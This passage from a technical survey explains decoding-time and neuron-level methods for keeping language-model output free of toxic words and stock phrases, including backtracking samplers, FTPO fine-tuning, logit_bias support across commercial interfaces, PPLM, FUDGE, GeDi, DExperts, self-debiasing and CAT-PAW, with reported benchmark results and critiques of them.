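The numerator gives more weight to sentences that are probable under the full model, and the denominator gives less weight to sentences the procedure was likely to propose. As the number of samples grows, the output approaches the conditional distribution, and even with few samples it never contains a listed expression. The method also re-tokenizes each candidate in the standard way before checking it, so it catches "catatonic" even when the model generated it as "cat", "at", "onic". Step 2 appears to require a lot of computation, because changing one token at a time in a 20-token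 draft, with GPT-2's vocabulary, yields about a million variants to score.

Ahmed's team tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts with Llama3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and a list of profanity and slurs. They measured toxicity with Perspective API and perplexity with the larger Llama3-70B.

| Controller | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity |
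|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.30% | 7.60% | 14.45 |
| Word filter | 32.43% | 6.93% | 14.50 |
| Locally constrained resampling | 28.00% | 6.35% | 14.50 |

Resampling cut the toxicity probability on toxic prompts by about 10 percentage points, compared with 6 for the word filter. The extra reduction came from enforcing the blocklist better, without using a toxicity classifier during generation. Still, 28% of toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation that contained nothing on the list. The absolute figures are hard to compare with other work because the paper gives the number of continuations per prompt as 5 in its results table and 25 in its main text. The nearly equal perplexities are weak evidence about fluency, for the reasons given earlier about outside-model perplexity.

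### Backtracking and soft bans

A sampler can also avoid leaving a word half-written by letting the model finish the banned phrase and then going back. The Antislop Sampler, which Paech and colleagues released with their paper, records every token and the probabilities from which the model drew it. After each new token, it searches the text for banned patterns. When it finds one, it returns to the pattern's first token, lowers that token's probability at that position, and draws again. If "catatonic" is banned, for example, "cat" becomes less likely only where the model followed it with "atonic".

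Backtracking doesn't achieve sentence-level conditioning, though. If the list contains only the swearword in "He's full of [swearword]", the sampler returns to the position after "of", where "himself" is the only option left. It would go back and reconsider "full" only if the list contained the whole phrase "full of [swearword]".

The sampler lowers the probability of the first token according to

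p(new) = p(old) · 10^(−10s),

where s is a strength setting between 0 and 1. Every 0.1 added to s divides the probability by another ten. At a temperature of 1 this is the same as subtracting about 23s from the logit. The sampler then applies min-p, a truncation rule that drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. If the draw produces the same token again, the sampler lets the phrase stand at that position, which also prevents an endless loop. Paech's team call this a soft ban.

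The worked example is an essay on tapestry weaving with "tapestry" on the list. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. With s = 0.2, "Tapestry" drops to 0.0099. "Mural" has only about 5% of that probability, so a min-p fraction of 10% removes it, and the essay can still be about tapestries. With s = 0.5, "Tapestry" drops to 0.0000099, about 2% of the probability of "Mural", so min-p removes "Tapestry" instead.

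The team also tested soft bans with prompts that required a listed phrase exactly three times in a 500-word story. At s = 0.4, the sampler removed 90% of listed patterns from ordinary writing and still fully allowed them when the prompt required them. A soft ban suits clichés but not slurs, because it lets a phrase through whenever the model is confident enough. For slurs, s = 1 works as a hard ban by dividing the probability by ten billion. If no unlisted alternative survives truncation at some position, the software can optionally switch off the sampling restrictions one by one until it finds one.

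The main experiment used Gemma-3-12B with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns and 1,000 writing prompts per condition. GPT-5 graded the stories on grammar, coherence, repetition and similar qualities. Stories written with no controller averaged 67.8 out of 100. The sampler removed every listed pattern and scored slightly higher. Token banning gave the first token of each pattern a logit bias of −100, and its score fell to 28 with the 8,000-pattern list. Its stories were repetitive, misspelled and incoherent, and the team consider the method unusable with 2,000 or more patterns.

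The collapse makes sense because so many patterns start with ordinary tokens. Banning the first token of "voice barely above a whisper", for example, removes the word "voice". But a first-token ban is a weak baseline. The experiment didn't include Gehman's rule, which would block only the token that completes the phrase, so we don't know how well that rule would handle thousands of patterns. Another limitation is that the quality scores come from a language model, and Paech's team recommends repeating the test with human raters. They list the suppression of toxic text as future work.

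Backtracking can also ban sentence patterns whose individual words are all acceptable. The team wrote regular expressions (search patterns with variable parts) for constructions like "It's not X, it's Y", which some models use 6.3 times as often as human writers. The sampler reduced the frequency of these constructions to zero in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model.

Enforcing the blocklist slows generation. Throughput fell by 69% with a list of 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, so the same text takes roughly 3 and 25 times as long. Paech's team describe these as worst-case figures. The version they tested runs through a model server's API and checks the text only after each chunk, so it discards more text than necessary. The content of the list probably matters as much as its length. These patterns were listed because the model writes them constantly, and a single story can trigger hundreds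 of backtracks. A list of slurs that the model seldom uses should slow generation far less.

### Training the ban into the weights

The slowdown led Paech's team to develop a fine-tuning method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), that uses the sampler's output as training data. Each backtrack supplies one training example, consisting of the text up to that point, the "rejected" token that began the banned pattern, and several "chosen" tokens that were plausible alternatives. For example, after "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara" and the chosen tokens are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

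Training minimises a loss with three parts:

L = L(pref) + λ(1) · L(target) + λ(2) · L(nontarget).

L(pref) pushes the logits of the chosen tokens above that of the rejected token. For each chosen token, let Δ be its logit minus the rejected token's. The penalty is log(1 + exp(m − Δ)), where m is a margin, multiplied by a weight that falls to zero as Δ approaches m. The default margin is 2, so L(pref) stops acting on a chosen token once it is about seven times as likely as the rejected one. L(target) penalises large changes to the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens but allows small ones. L(nontarget) penalises any change to the logits of the rest of the vocabulary. The λs weight L(target) and L(nontarget).

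The restraints matter because the banned tokens are the ones the model gives the highest probability, and removing them takes large changes. Effectively disabling the margin cut-off lowered the writing score from 67.9 to 19.6 and made the model repeat single words. Removing the penalty on the chosen and rejected tokens gave a score of 39.7. Making that penalty eight times stronger preserved writing quality, but the model then dropped only 56% of the listed patterns.

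The team compared FTPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method for training a model to prefer one answer over another. DPO used the same examples, with one chosen token each. DPO has no cut-off, so training keeps pushing the chosen and rejected logits apart.

| Gemma-3-12B | Listed patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
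| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 4,000 patterns | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 4,000 patterns | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

The damage from DPO is clearest in the long stories, which run to about 30,000 tokens and are judged by Claude Sonnet 4. The lexical diversity score combines several measures of vocabulary variety, with the untrained model set to 100.

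DPO did poorly partly because of its settings. A parameter called β controls how strongly DPO holds the model to its original behaviour, and the table uses β = 0.1. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, DPO with β = 1 removed 75% of the patterns while keeping the loss of quality below 1%, compared with 94% removed by FTPO. FTPO still has a clear advantage, but a much smaller one than in the table.

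FTPO also has side effects. With 2,000 patterns, Gemma's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 59.0% to 55.9%, but with 8,000 patterns it didn't fall. Llama-3.3-70B tended to become repetitive under this kind of training, so the team trained only its output layer, which removed just 66% of the listed patterns.

A model trained with FTPO runs at its normal speed but still lets through some listed patterns (8% to 17% of them in Gemma). That is fine for a name like "Elara" but not for a slur. Someone who needs both speed and a guarantee could run the trained model under the sampler with a hard ban, and the sampler should then backtrack much less often.

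### Which commercial interfaces accept token biases

A word filter on a closed model depends on what the provider permits, and the parameter to look for is logit_bias. In October 2026 OpenAI still listed it in the reference for Chat Completions, one of its two main interfaces for text. The customer supplies token IDs, each with a number between −100 and 100, and OpenAI adds that number to the token's logit before sampling. A value of −100 should ban the token.

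These biases are fixed for the whole request, so they can't depend on the preceding text, as Gehman's rule does. To stop "catatonic", a customer has to ban either "cat" or "atonic" everywhere. Banning "atonic" does less harm, since few other words need it, but it leaves half-written words. Fixed biases work well only for words that are a single token, and a long list of multi-token entries leads to the kind of token banning that ruined Gemma's stories.

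Support is also disappearing on newer models, many of which write out hidden reasoning before they answer.

| Interface | Treatment of logit_bias |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Chat Completions (October 2026) | Accepted in general, but support varies by model |
| OpenAI's reasoning models on Microsoft Azure, up to GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | Not supported |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 models (November 2026) | The guide to the models doesn't mention it |
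| Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface (November 2026) | Ignored |

The Azure entry comes from Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud and lists logit_bias among the parameters that reasoning models don't support. For the newest models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probability settings whenever reasoning is on, which it always is in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The guide doesn't mention logit_bias, so developers can't rely on it in these models without testing it.

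Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models run on Claude. The interface ignores logit_bias and returns no error, so a filter moved over from OpenAI would appear to work while blocking nothing. A quick check for any provider is to set the bias for the token "the", with its leading space, to −100 and ask for a paragraph of ordinary English. If the paragraph is full of "the", the bias has no effect.

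The Antislop Sampler isn't a substitute on these models because its version for remote interfaces needs log probabilities for the most likely tokens, which Anthropic's compatible interface doesn't return and the GPT-6 models don't offer while reasoning. Customers can use the prompt to ask the model to avoid the listed words, as OpenAI's guide suggests for stock phrases like "delve". They can also use the draft-and-discard method described above, which needs only the text, by checking each reply against the list and requesting a new one if it fails. Stop sequences, strings at which the model stops writing, can end a bad draft early, but OpenAI allows only four per request and doesn't support them on the older reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

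## Reweighting the next token with a learned controller

A word filter multiplies each token's probability by either 0 or 1. A learned controller can multiply it by any positive number, and that number can depend on the text so far. Most of these methods fit one formula:

p̃(w | x) ∝ p(w | x) · r(w, x)^λ,

where x is the text so far, w is a candidate for the next token, p is the model's own probability and r is the controller's rating of w. The symbol ∝ means that a final division makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponent λ is the strength setting. At λ = 0 the controller has no effect, and at λ = 2 every rating counts twice. The methods differ mainly in where r comes from and how much of the text it takes into account.

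Most published results date from 2019 to 2022 and concern GPT-2, so they are more useful for comparing the methods than for judging how well the methods would work today.

### One fixed score per token

Vocabulary shifting changes each token's logit by a fixed amount, regardless of the text so far. Gehman and colleagues used labelled web documents to learn two numbers for every token in GPT-2's vocabulary, representing its association with toxic and non-toxic text. At each step they added β W·t to the logits, where W holds the pairs for all tokens, t encodes non-toxic text as the target, and β is the strength of the shift, which they set to 3.

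Vocabulary shifting works like a graded blocklist. It can make "disgrace" less likely without banning it, and nobody has to decide which words to list. But each token's score is the same in every sentence, so "her" gets the same adjustment after "he grabbed" as after "he thanked". The method lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.39 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.88 to 0.80 on toxic ones, roughly what the word filter achieved.

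### Changing hidden states with a classifier

PPLM, short for Plug and Play Language Model, does take the text into account. A transformer stores vectors called keys and values for every earlier token, and its attention components use them to compute later tokens. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, change these stored vectors before each new token:

1. A small classifier estimates from the model's hidden states how likely the text is to have the attribute a.
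2. Backpropagation, the algorithm normally used for training, finds the direction in which a small change to the keys and values would raise that estimate most.
3. PPLM moves the keys and values a short way in that direction, and repeats the process 3 to 10 times.
4. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the altered vectors and samples a token.

If H stands for the keys and values and ΔH for the accumulated change, each update is

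ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, with g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH),

where α is the step size and γ controls how far the method rescales the gradient g. To remove an attribute, PPLM follows the gradient in the opposite direction.

PPLM's classifier can be a single layer with about 1,000 parameters, or a list of topic words, which needs no training. With a list of science words, PPLM's continuation of "The potato" also contained related words that weren't on the list, such as "health".

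Without restraints, the updates soon produce nonsense that satisfies the classifier. PPLM therefore penalises divergence between the altered and original next-token distributions. It also samples from a weighted geometric mean of the two, with a weight of 0.8 to 0.95 on the altered one. The method is slow because every update requires a forward and a backward pass through the model. It also needs the model's weights, whereas the methods below need only its logits.

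### Rating candidates with Bayes' rule

FUDGE leaves the hidden states alone and rates each candidate token directly. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, start from Bayes' rule:

P(w | x, a) ∝ P(w | x) · P(a | x, w).

The first factor is the model's own probability for w. The second, which a classifier estimates, is the probability that the finished text will have attribute a if w comes next. To train the classifier to predict a complete text's label from its beginning, Yang and Klein cut each labelled text off after every token and gave each fragment the label of the complete text.

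This forecast addresses the word filter's problem with "He's full". In that example, "of" had a probability of 0.8 and led to a swearword in 90% of cases, while "time" had a probability of 0.2 and was always clean. A perfect classifier would rate "of" at 0.1 and "time" at 1. Multiplying these ratings by the model's probabilities gives 0.08 and 0.20, or 0.29 and 0.71 after rescaling. These are exactly the probabilities the two words would have if we sampled sentences from the model and kept only the clean ones, but FUDGE doesn't need to write and discard drafts to get them. A real classifier only approximates these probabilities, so FUDGE can't guarantee the attribute.

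Yang and Klein tested planning ahead on poetry, where a program can check the result. Given the first line of a Shakespeare couplet, GPT-2 Medium had to add a second line that rhymed, kept to iambic pentameter and ended a sentence. FUDGE used one classifier for each property and added their log-probabilities. It succeeded on 44% of 154 couplets, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for PPLM or plain GPT-2. In one couplet, "clear" would have fitted the sentence as the eighth syllable, but FUDGE wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" fell on the tenth, where it had to rhyme with "fear". The perplexity of the lines rose from 44 to 71, though a strict verse form would probably raise it under any method.

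The drawback is that the classifier must evaluate every candidate separately. FUDGE keeps this affordable by using small classifiers and rating only the 200 likeliest tokens. GeDi, from Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2021), in *GeDi*, rates the whole vocabulary at once. It uses a class-conditional language model, which predicts text differently depending on a label at the start, such as "positive" or "negative". The model runs twice per step, once with the wanted label c and once with its opposite c̄, and Bayes' rule turns the two sets of probabilities into a rating for every token:

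P(c | x, w) = P(x, w | c)^(1/t) / (P(x, w | c)^(1/t) + P(x, w | c̄)^(1/t)).

Here t is the length of the text including w. Without the exponent 1/t, the evidence from a long text would push every candidate's rating to nearly 0 or 1, leaving no way to choose among them. GeDi then multiplies each token's base-model probability by its rating raised to a power that sets the steering strength, and removes some of the lowest-rated tokens.

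Comparing two labels cancels out whatever they have in common. Suppose the class-conditional model learned from film reviews and the text so far is "The party was". The model might give "cinematic" a probability of 0.2 under both labels, and "amazing" 0.09 under "positive" but 0.01 under "negative". If we ignore the earlier text and the exponent, "cinematic" gets a neutral rating of 0.5 and "amazing" gets 0.9. When Krause's team generated text directly from such a model, it tended to turn every prompt into a film review, but when they used the same model to guide GPT-2, it controlled the sentiment of continuations of book chapters.

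### Contrasting an expert with an anti-expert

DExperts also compares two models, but skips the classification step. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic comments (the expert) and another on toxic comments (the anti-expert). At each step all three models process the same text, and the next token comes from

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)),

where z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α is the weight. This is the same as multiplying each token's probability by (P⁺ / P⁻)^α, the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, and rescaling. A token that both models consider equally likely has a ratio of 1.

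In the referee example, suppose the ratios are those in the third column.

| Next word | Model's probability | Expert ÷ anti-expert | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bastard | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.04 | under 0.01 |
| idiot | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| disgrace | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| professional | 0.15 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| surprise | 0.10 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Any of the three insults | 0.75 | | 0.22 | 0.03 |

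With DExperts at weight 1, the probability of an insult falls from 0.75 to 0.22. A filter that blocks "bastard" and "idiot" lowers it only to 0.44. DExperts also makes "disgrace" less likely, because the anti-expert assigns it a higher probability than the expert does. At weight 2, the probability of an insult is about 0.03.

Liu's team truncated the base model's distribution with top-p at 0.9 before adding the experts' logits, so that a high ratio couldn't make an incoherent, low-probability token likely. As a result, DExperts also can't choose a harmless word if the base model gives it a low probability.

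The team trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no annotator had called toxic. Any bias in those labels passes into the controller. The expert mainly serves to match the anti-expert's subject matter and tone, so that the difference between them isolates toxicity. Text generated by the expert alone still had a toxicity probability of 0.464, barely below that of text from plain GPT-2.

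### The 2021 comparison

Liu's team compared the methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with GPT-2 Large as the base model, a weight of 2 and 25 continuations per prompt. They ran PPLM on only 1,000 of the prompts because it takes a lot of computation. The counts in the last two columns are relative to text length.

| Controller | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct words | Distinct three-word sequences |
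|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic documents (DAPT) | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

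DExperts cut the toxicity probability by about three quarters. Small experts, with a sixth of the base model's parameters, reduced toxicity slightly more than large ones but had higher perplexity. The anti-expert-only version, which uses the base model in place of the expert, was clearly less fluent and more repetitive. GeDi had the highest perplexity in the table, which may be partly due to its recommended penalty on repeated words.

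Human raters confirmed the direction of the result, but by a much smaller margin. When they compared single continuations, they judged DExperts less toxic more often than every other method. In the comparison with plain GPT-2, they judged DExperts less toxic 10 percentage points more often than GPT-2. This gap looks small next to the difference in the table because most continuations are harmless with or without a controller. If every prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.520 over 25 continuations would mean that about 3% of individual continuations are toxic, and 0.128 would mean about 0.5%.

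DExperts also needs little data. It lowered toxicity about as much as GeDi after three minutes of fine-tuning on one GPU, using about 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of non-toxic text. A company with its own definition of unacceptable text could label that many examples in a few days.

DExperts can also steer sentiment, using experts that were each trained on fewer than 5,000 film reviews. On neutral prompts, it raised the share of positive continuations from 50% to 94%, compared with 86% for GeDi. It did much worse on prompts that plain GPT-2 always continued negatively, where only 36% of its continuations were positive. That share fell to 4% when it used only a negative anti-expert. Steering away from negative text is evidently not enough to produce positive text, so adding an attribute requires an expert that models it.

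Changing the style of an existing sentence was harder. Liu's team combined sentiment experts with a model that reproduces its input, and asked for a positive version of "Great food but horrible staff and very very rude workers!" The output, "A very nice restaurant", has the right tone but leaves out the complaint.

### Using the model as its own anti-expert

Self-debiasing replaces the anti-expert with a prompt. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, run the same model twice at each step. One run continues the text as usual. The other continues it after an introduction such as "The following text contains" and a description of the unwanted attribute, for example "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". Words that suit the description become more likely in the second run. For each word, the method calculates

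Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | introduction, x)

and lowers the word's probability if Δ is negative. All other words keep their probabilities, apart from the final rescaling.

Suppose the introduction changes the referee probabilities to 0.40 for "bastard", 0.30 for "idiot", 0.18 for "disgrace", 0.07 for "professional" and 0.05 for "surprise". Only "bastard" and "idiot" have become more likely. The simplest version of the method sets both to zero, as a blocklist of those two words would. The method in effect creates a new blocklist at every step, so it can block "her" after "he grabbed" and allow it elsewhere. A gentler version scales the probabilities down according to Δ instead of setting them to zero.

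Self-debiasing needs no labelled text or second model, but the model must be able to recognise the attribute. Schick and colleagues tested this by asking models whether a text contained, for example, a threat, and comparing the answers with Perspective's labels. Across six attributes, the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance, the largest was right 73% of the time, and T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, was right 87% of the time. The approach therefore suits larger models better, whereas learned controllers usually suit them less well.

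### Time and extra models

Liu's team timed each method on the same GPU.

| Method | Added at generation | Seconds per 20-token continuation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, plain or fine-tuned | nothing | 0.094 |
| DExperts, small | two models of 124 million parameters | 0.186 |
| DExperts, medium | two models of 355 million | 0.240 |
| GeDi | one model of about 355 million, run twice | 0.276 |
| DExperts, large | two models of 774 million | 0.334 |
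| PPLM | a small classifier and repeated gradient updates | 25.39 |

PPLM took 270 times as long as plain GPT-2, which rules it out for most products. DExperts took between 2 and 3.6 times as long, depending on the size of the experts. The relative slowdown shrinks as the base model grows, because the guide can stay small. When Krause and colleagues used their 345-million-parameter guide with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, the time per token rose by only 58%. However, all the models have to fit in memory together.

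Training takes about three hours for the small pair of toxicity experts and 16 for the large pair. The experts can only steer models with the same vocabulary, because the method adds logits token by token. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a tokenizer, so Liu's team could use their GPT-2 experts to steer GPT-3, and cut its toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111. Steering a newer open-weight model requires training new experts, most conveniently from a smaller model of the same family.

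### Why fluency falls as the weight rises

The base model's probabilities carry nearly all the information about grammar and sense. Raising the weight leaves them unchanged but multiplies them by more extreme ratios. In the referee example, "professional" rises from 0.15 to 0.74 at weight 2, and a high enough weight would make it the most likely word even if it made no sense, because it has the highest ratio. Errors grow too. If a neutral word happens to have a ratio of 1.2, weight 2 turns that into 1.44, and the weight of 3.2 that Liu's team used for sentiment turns it into 1.8. This amplification happens at every token, including the many unrelated to the attribute.

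Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, trace the loss of fluency to this last point. They used PPLM to write about military matters, starting from "The potato". At a low strength setting, the text described a popular vegetable. At twice that strength, it described an army attacking potato plants. At three times the low setting, it called the potato "one of the world's first war weapons" and then broke down into "it was war war for war". Just before the breakdown, the most likely next words under plain GPT-2 were about crops and food, but PPLM ranked "war" first, even though no military word fitted there.

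Their remedy, CAT-PAW, varies the strength from token to token. It multiplies the exponent λ by a factor

f = (Σ p(w | x)) / τ,

where the sum runs over a list of words that express the attribute and τ is a threshold. If the base model is already likely to write a listed word, f is above 1 and the controller acts more strongly. If not, the controller mostly stays out of the way. With "bastard" and "idiot" on the list and a threshold of 0.1, f is 5.5 after "The referee was a total" but close to 0 after "The referee", where the next word is probably "was". The team also trained a network to estimate f, but the word list usually gave a better trade-off.

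To measure the trade-off, Gu's team raised the strength step by step and recorded how much perplexity each gain in positive sentiment cost.

| Controller | Perplexity added per 10 points of positivity | With CAT-PAW's word list |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 13.7 | 5.7 |
| GeDi | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| FUDGE | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| DExperts | 6.5 | 3.0 |

Comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows, because the controllers ran with different top-k settings. The sentiment test also used only two prompts, "My dog died" and "The food is awful". Human ratings of each method at its best setting agree with these results for FUDGE, whose control improved markedly with no loss of fluency, but ratings for DExperts barely changed.

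In the toxicity tests, CAT-PAW mainly helped preserve fluency. On two prompts that reliably lead GPT-2 to produce toxic text, the average toxicity score was 75% without a controller and 29% with DExperts at its best setting. Adding CAT-PAW to DExperts raised toxicity slightly, to 31%, but lowered perplexity from 33.8 to 20.8, close to plain GPT-2's 19.6.

However, CAT-PAW's remedy brings back a weakness of blocklists. After "he grabbed", no listed word is likely, so CAT-PAW would weaken the controller just before the risky "her", where its sensitivity to context is most useful. Gu and colleagues ran into a related problem with military topics, where "tank" and "company" also have civilian meanings. They concede that the method doesn't suit styles that keyword lists can't capture, such as clickbait.

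### Methods and tests since 2025

Newer methods let the controller evaluate a complete draft. BOLT, from 2023, adds adjustable biases to the logits and, as *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) explains, optimises them for both the attribute and fluency. Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, developed a faster and more stable alternative, which works in rounds:

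1. The model writes a full draft.
2. A classifier scores the draft, and its gradients show which token substitutions would improve the score. The method samples a "bias token" for each position accordingly.
3. The model writes the text again from left to right. At each position, the method lowers a candidate's logit in proportion to the squared distance between its embedding (the vector that represents the token) and that of the bias token.
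4. After several rounds, the method returns the draft with the best classifier score.

The bias tokens don't need to form a sentence, because they only pull the new draft towards words with similar meanings. The model still writes the text, which helps keep it fluent.

On 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, drafting and revising gave an average maximum toxicity of 0.211, compared with 0.264 for BOLT. Perspective labelled 6.8% of the text toxic for both methods, so the most toxic outputs were milder but toxic text was equally common. Perplexity was slightly better than BOLT's (25.6 against 27.3), and a grammar score was slightly worse (0.81 against 0.83). The method generated 23 tokens per second, compared with 9.5 for BOLT. The comparison includes neither DExperts nor an uncontrolled model, and Perspective changed between 2021 and 2025, so it's unclear from these figures whether drafting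 and revising works better than DExperts' use of an expert and an anti-expert.

On sentiment, the classifier that guided the method rated its text 99% positive on average, and two outside classifiers rated it 89% and 98%. All three rated BOLT's text lower, at 90% for the guiding classifier and 75% and 88% for the outside ones.

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, May 2026) retested DExperts, using the original experts with GPT-2 Small and drawing one continuation per prompt. For non-toxic prompts, 4.2% of continuations scored as toxic without a controller, and none did with DExperts. This supports the 2021 finding, but a test that scores one continuation per prompt is far easier to pass than one that scores the worst of 25. The DExperts run also used a penalty on repeated words that the settings for the plain GPT-2 run don't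 include.

Surana and colleagues then used prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful statements about minorities that avoid slurs and swearing. Perspective rated 1.5% of the continuations toxic, which the team present as evidence that DExperts is brittle against implicit hate. The experiment doesn't establish this because it has no run without DExperts on the same prompts, so the controller may have removed most of the toxicity or hardly any. Perspective is also poor at detecting implicit hate, so the true rate could be well above 1.5%. An anti-expert trained on openly abusive comments could still plausibly miss politely worded prejudice, and the team suggest training one on ToxiGen.

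In the replication, DExperts also took ten times as long as plain GPT-2, 2.0 seconds against 0.2. Running three models of equal size should take only about three times as long as running one, so much of the slowdown probably comes from the implementation. On ToxiGen the time rose to 3.2 seconds. The continuations there were up to 30 tokens long instead of 20, which alone would bring the time to about 3 seconds. The team attribute the rise to the difficulty of the prompts, but DExperts does the same computation for an easy prompt as for a hard one.

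Other work from 2026 tries to avoid the extra machinery. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) still adjusts logits, but notes that GeDi and DExperts require separately trained models and additional passes. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) works only through a model's text interface, without logits, so it can be used with closed services.

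## Changing neurons and internal features

Most decoding-time controllers adjust the network's output scores without changing the network itself. A neuron-level controller changes the computation that produces those scores, and the main difficulty is choosing which neurons to change. In the simplest case, the controller multiplies their activations by a constant.

### Raising neurons that promote harmless words

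A feed-forward layer's output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. Geva and colleagues worked out what one term of this sum does to the next word. If e(w) is the fixed vector from which the model computes the logit of word w, then adding m(i) · v(i) to the residual stream multiplies the weight of w by

exp(m(i) · s), where s = e(w) · v(i) is the value vector's fixed score for w.

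Suppose a value vector in the last layer has a score of 0.5 for "thanks" and −0.5 for "idiot". At an activation of 3, it multiplies the weight of "thanks" by about 4.5 and divides the weight of "idiot" by the same factor.

To find out whether the high-scoring words have anything in common, graduate students read the top 30 tokens of 120 randomly chosen value vectors from the smallest GPT-2. They looked for patterns that covered at least four tokens, such as units of measurement. About 37% of the tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. The output of a whole layer was harder to interpret than a single neuron's value vector. Only 12% of the layer's top tokens fitted a pattern other than common words and punctuation.

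Geva's team then studied how a word becomes the model's first choice by looking at the ten neurons that contributed most to a layer's output in a larger GPT-2. When a word rose to first place and stayed there, these neurons gave it an average score of 1.3, and the highest of the ten scores averaged 8.5. When a word lost first place, they gave it an average score of 0.1. The layers had promoted other words past it while hardly pushing it down.

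This suggested a way to reduce toxicity without changing the neurons that promote insults. The team searched the top tokens for words like "safe" and "peace" and picked ten value vectors, which took less than five minutes. Their top tokens include "respectful", "peaceful", "should", "thank" and "apologies". The team then set all ten activations to 3, a high value for this model, regardless of the text. GPT-2 Medium has about 98,000 value vectors, so the change affects 0.01% of them.

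On the 1,225 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, a larger drop than a word filter achieved. Threats fell from 16.4% to 6.0%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. With ten vectors picked instead at random from those whose top tokens Perspective rated as harmless, toxicity fell only to 52.7%. Words like "thank" and "safe" evidently reduce toxicity more than merely inoffensive ones, perhaps because they make a polite continuation more likely.

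The method holds the activations at 3 in every context, so it pushes a recipe or a match report towards apologies and thanks as strongly as it pushes an argument. The test used continuations of only 20 tokens, which are too short to show how tiresome this might become.

### Scoring each neuron as a classifier

Reading a neuron's top tokens works only if the attribute has a recognisable vocabulary. The alternative is to look at which texts activate the neuron. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff proposed a method for this in 2022, and Suau and colleagues adapted it to toxicity in 2024:

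1. Collect sentences with and without the attribute. The 2024 study used 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from a Jigsaw dataset.
2. Run each sentence through the model and record every neuron's highest activation on any token.
3. Measure how well that one number separates the two groups of sentences.
4. Call the neurons that separate them best the expert neurons.

The 2024 study measures how well a neuron separates toxic from non-toxic sentences with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence activates the neuron more strongly than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A neuron unrelated to toxicity scores about 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

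A high AUROC doesn't prove that a neuron causes toxic text, since the neuron might respond to insults without helping to produce them. Suau's team tested for causation in MPT-7B, an open-weight model. Dampening the expert neurons lowered toxicity, while dampening randomly chosen neurons raised perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged. The expert neurons, as a group, therefore contribute to toxic output.

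To inject a concept, the 2022 method fixed each expert neuron at its average highest activation on sentences that contained the concept, so the network computed as if the concept were already present. The 2022 paper mentioned that trying to remove a concept by fixing its expert neurons at zero had failed, but gave no figures.

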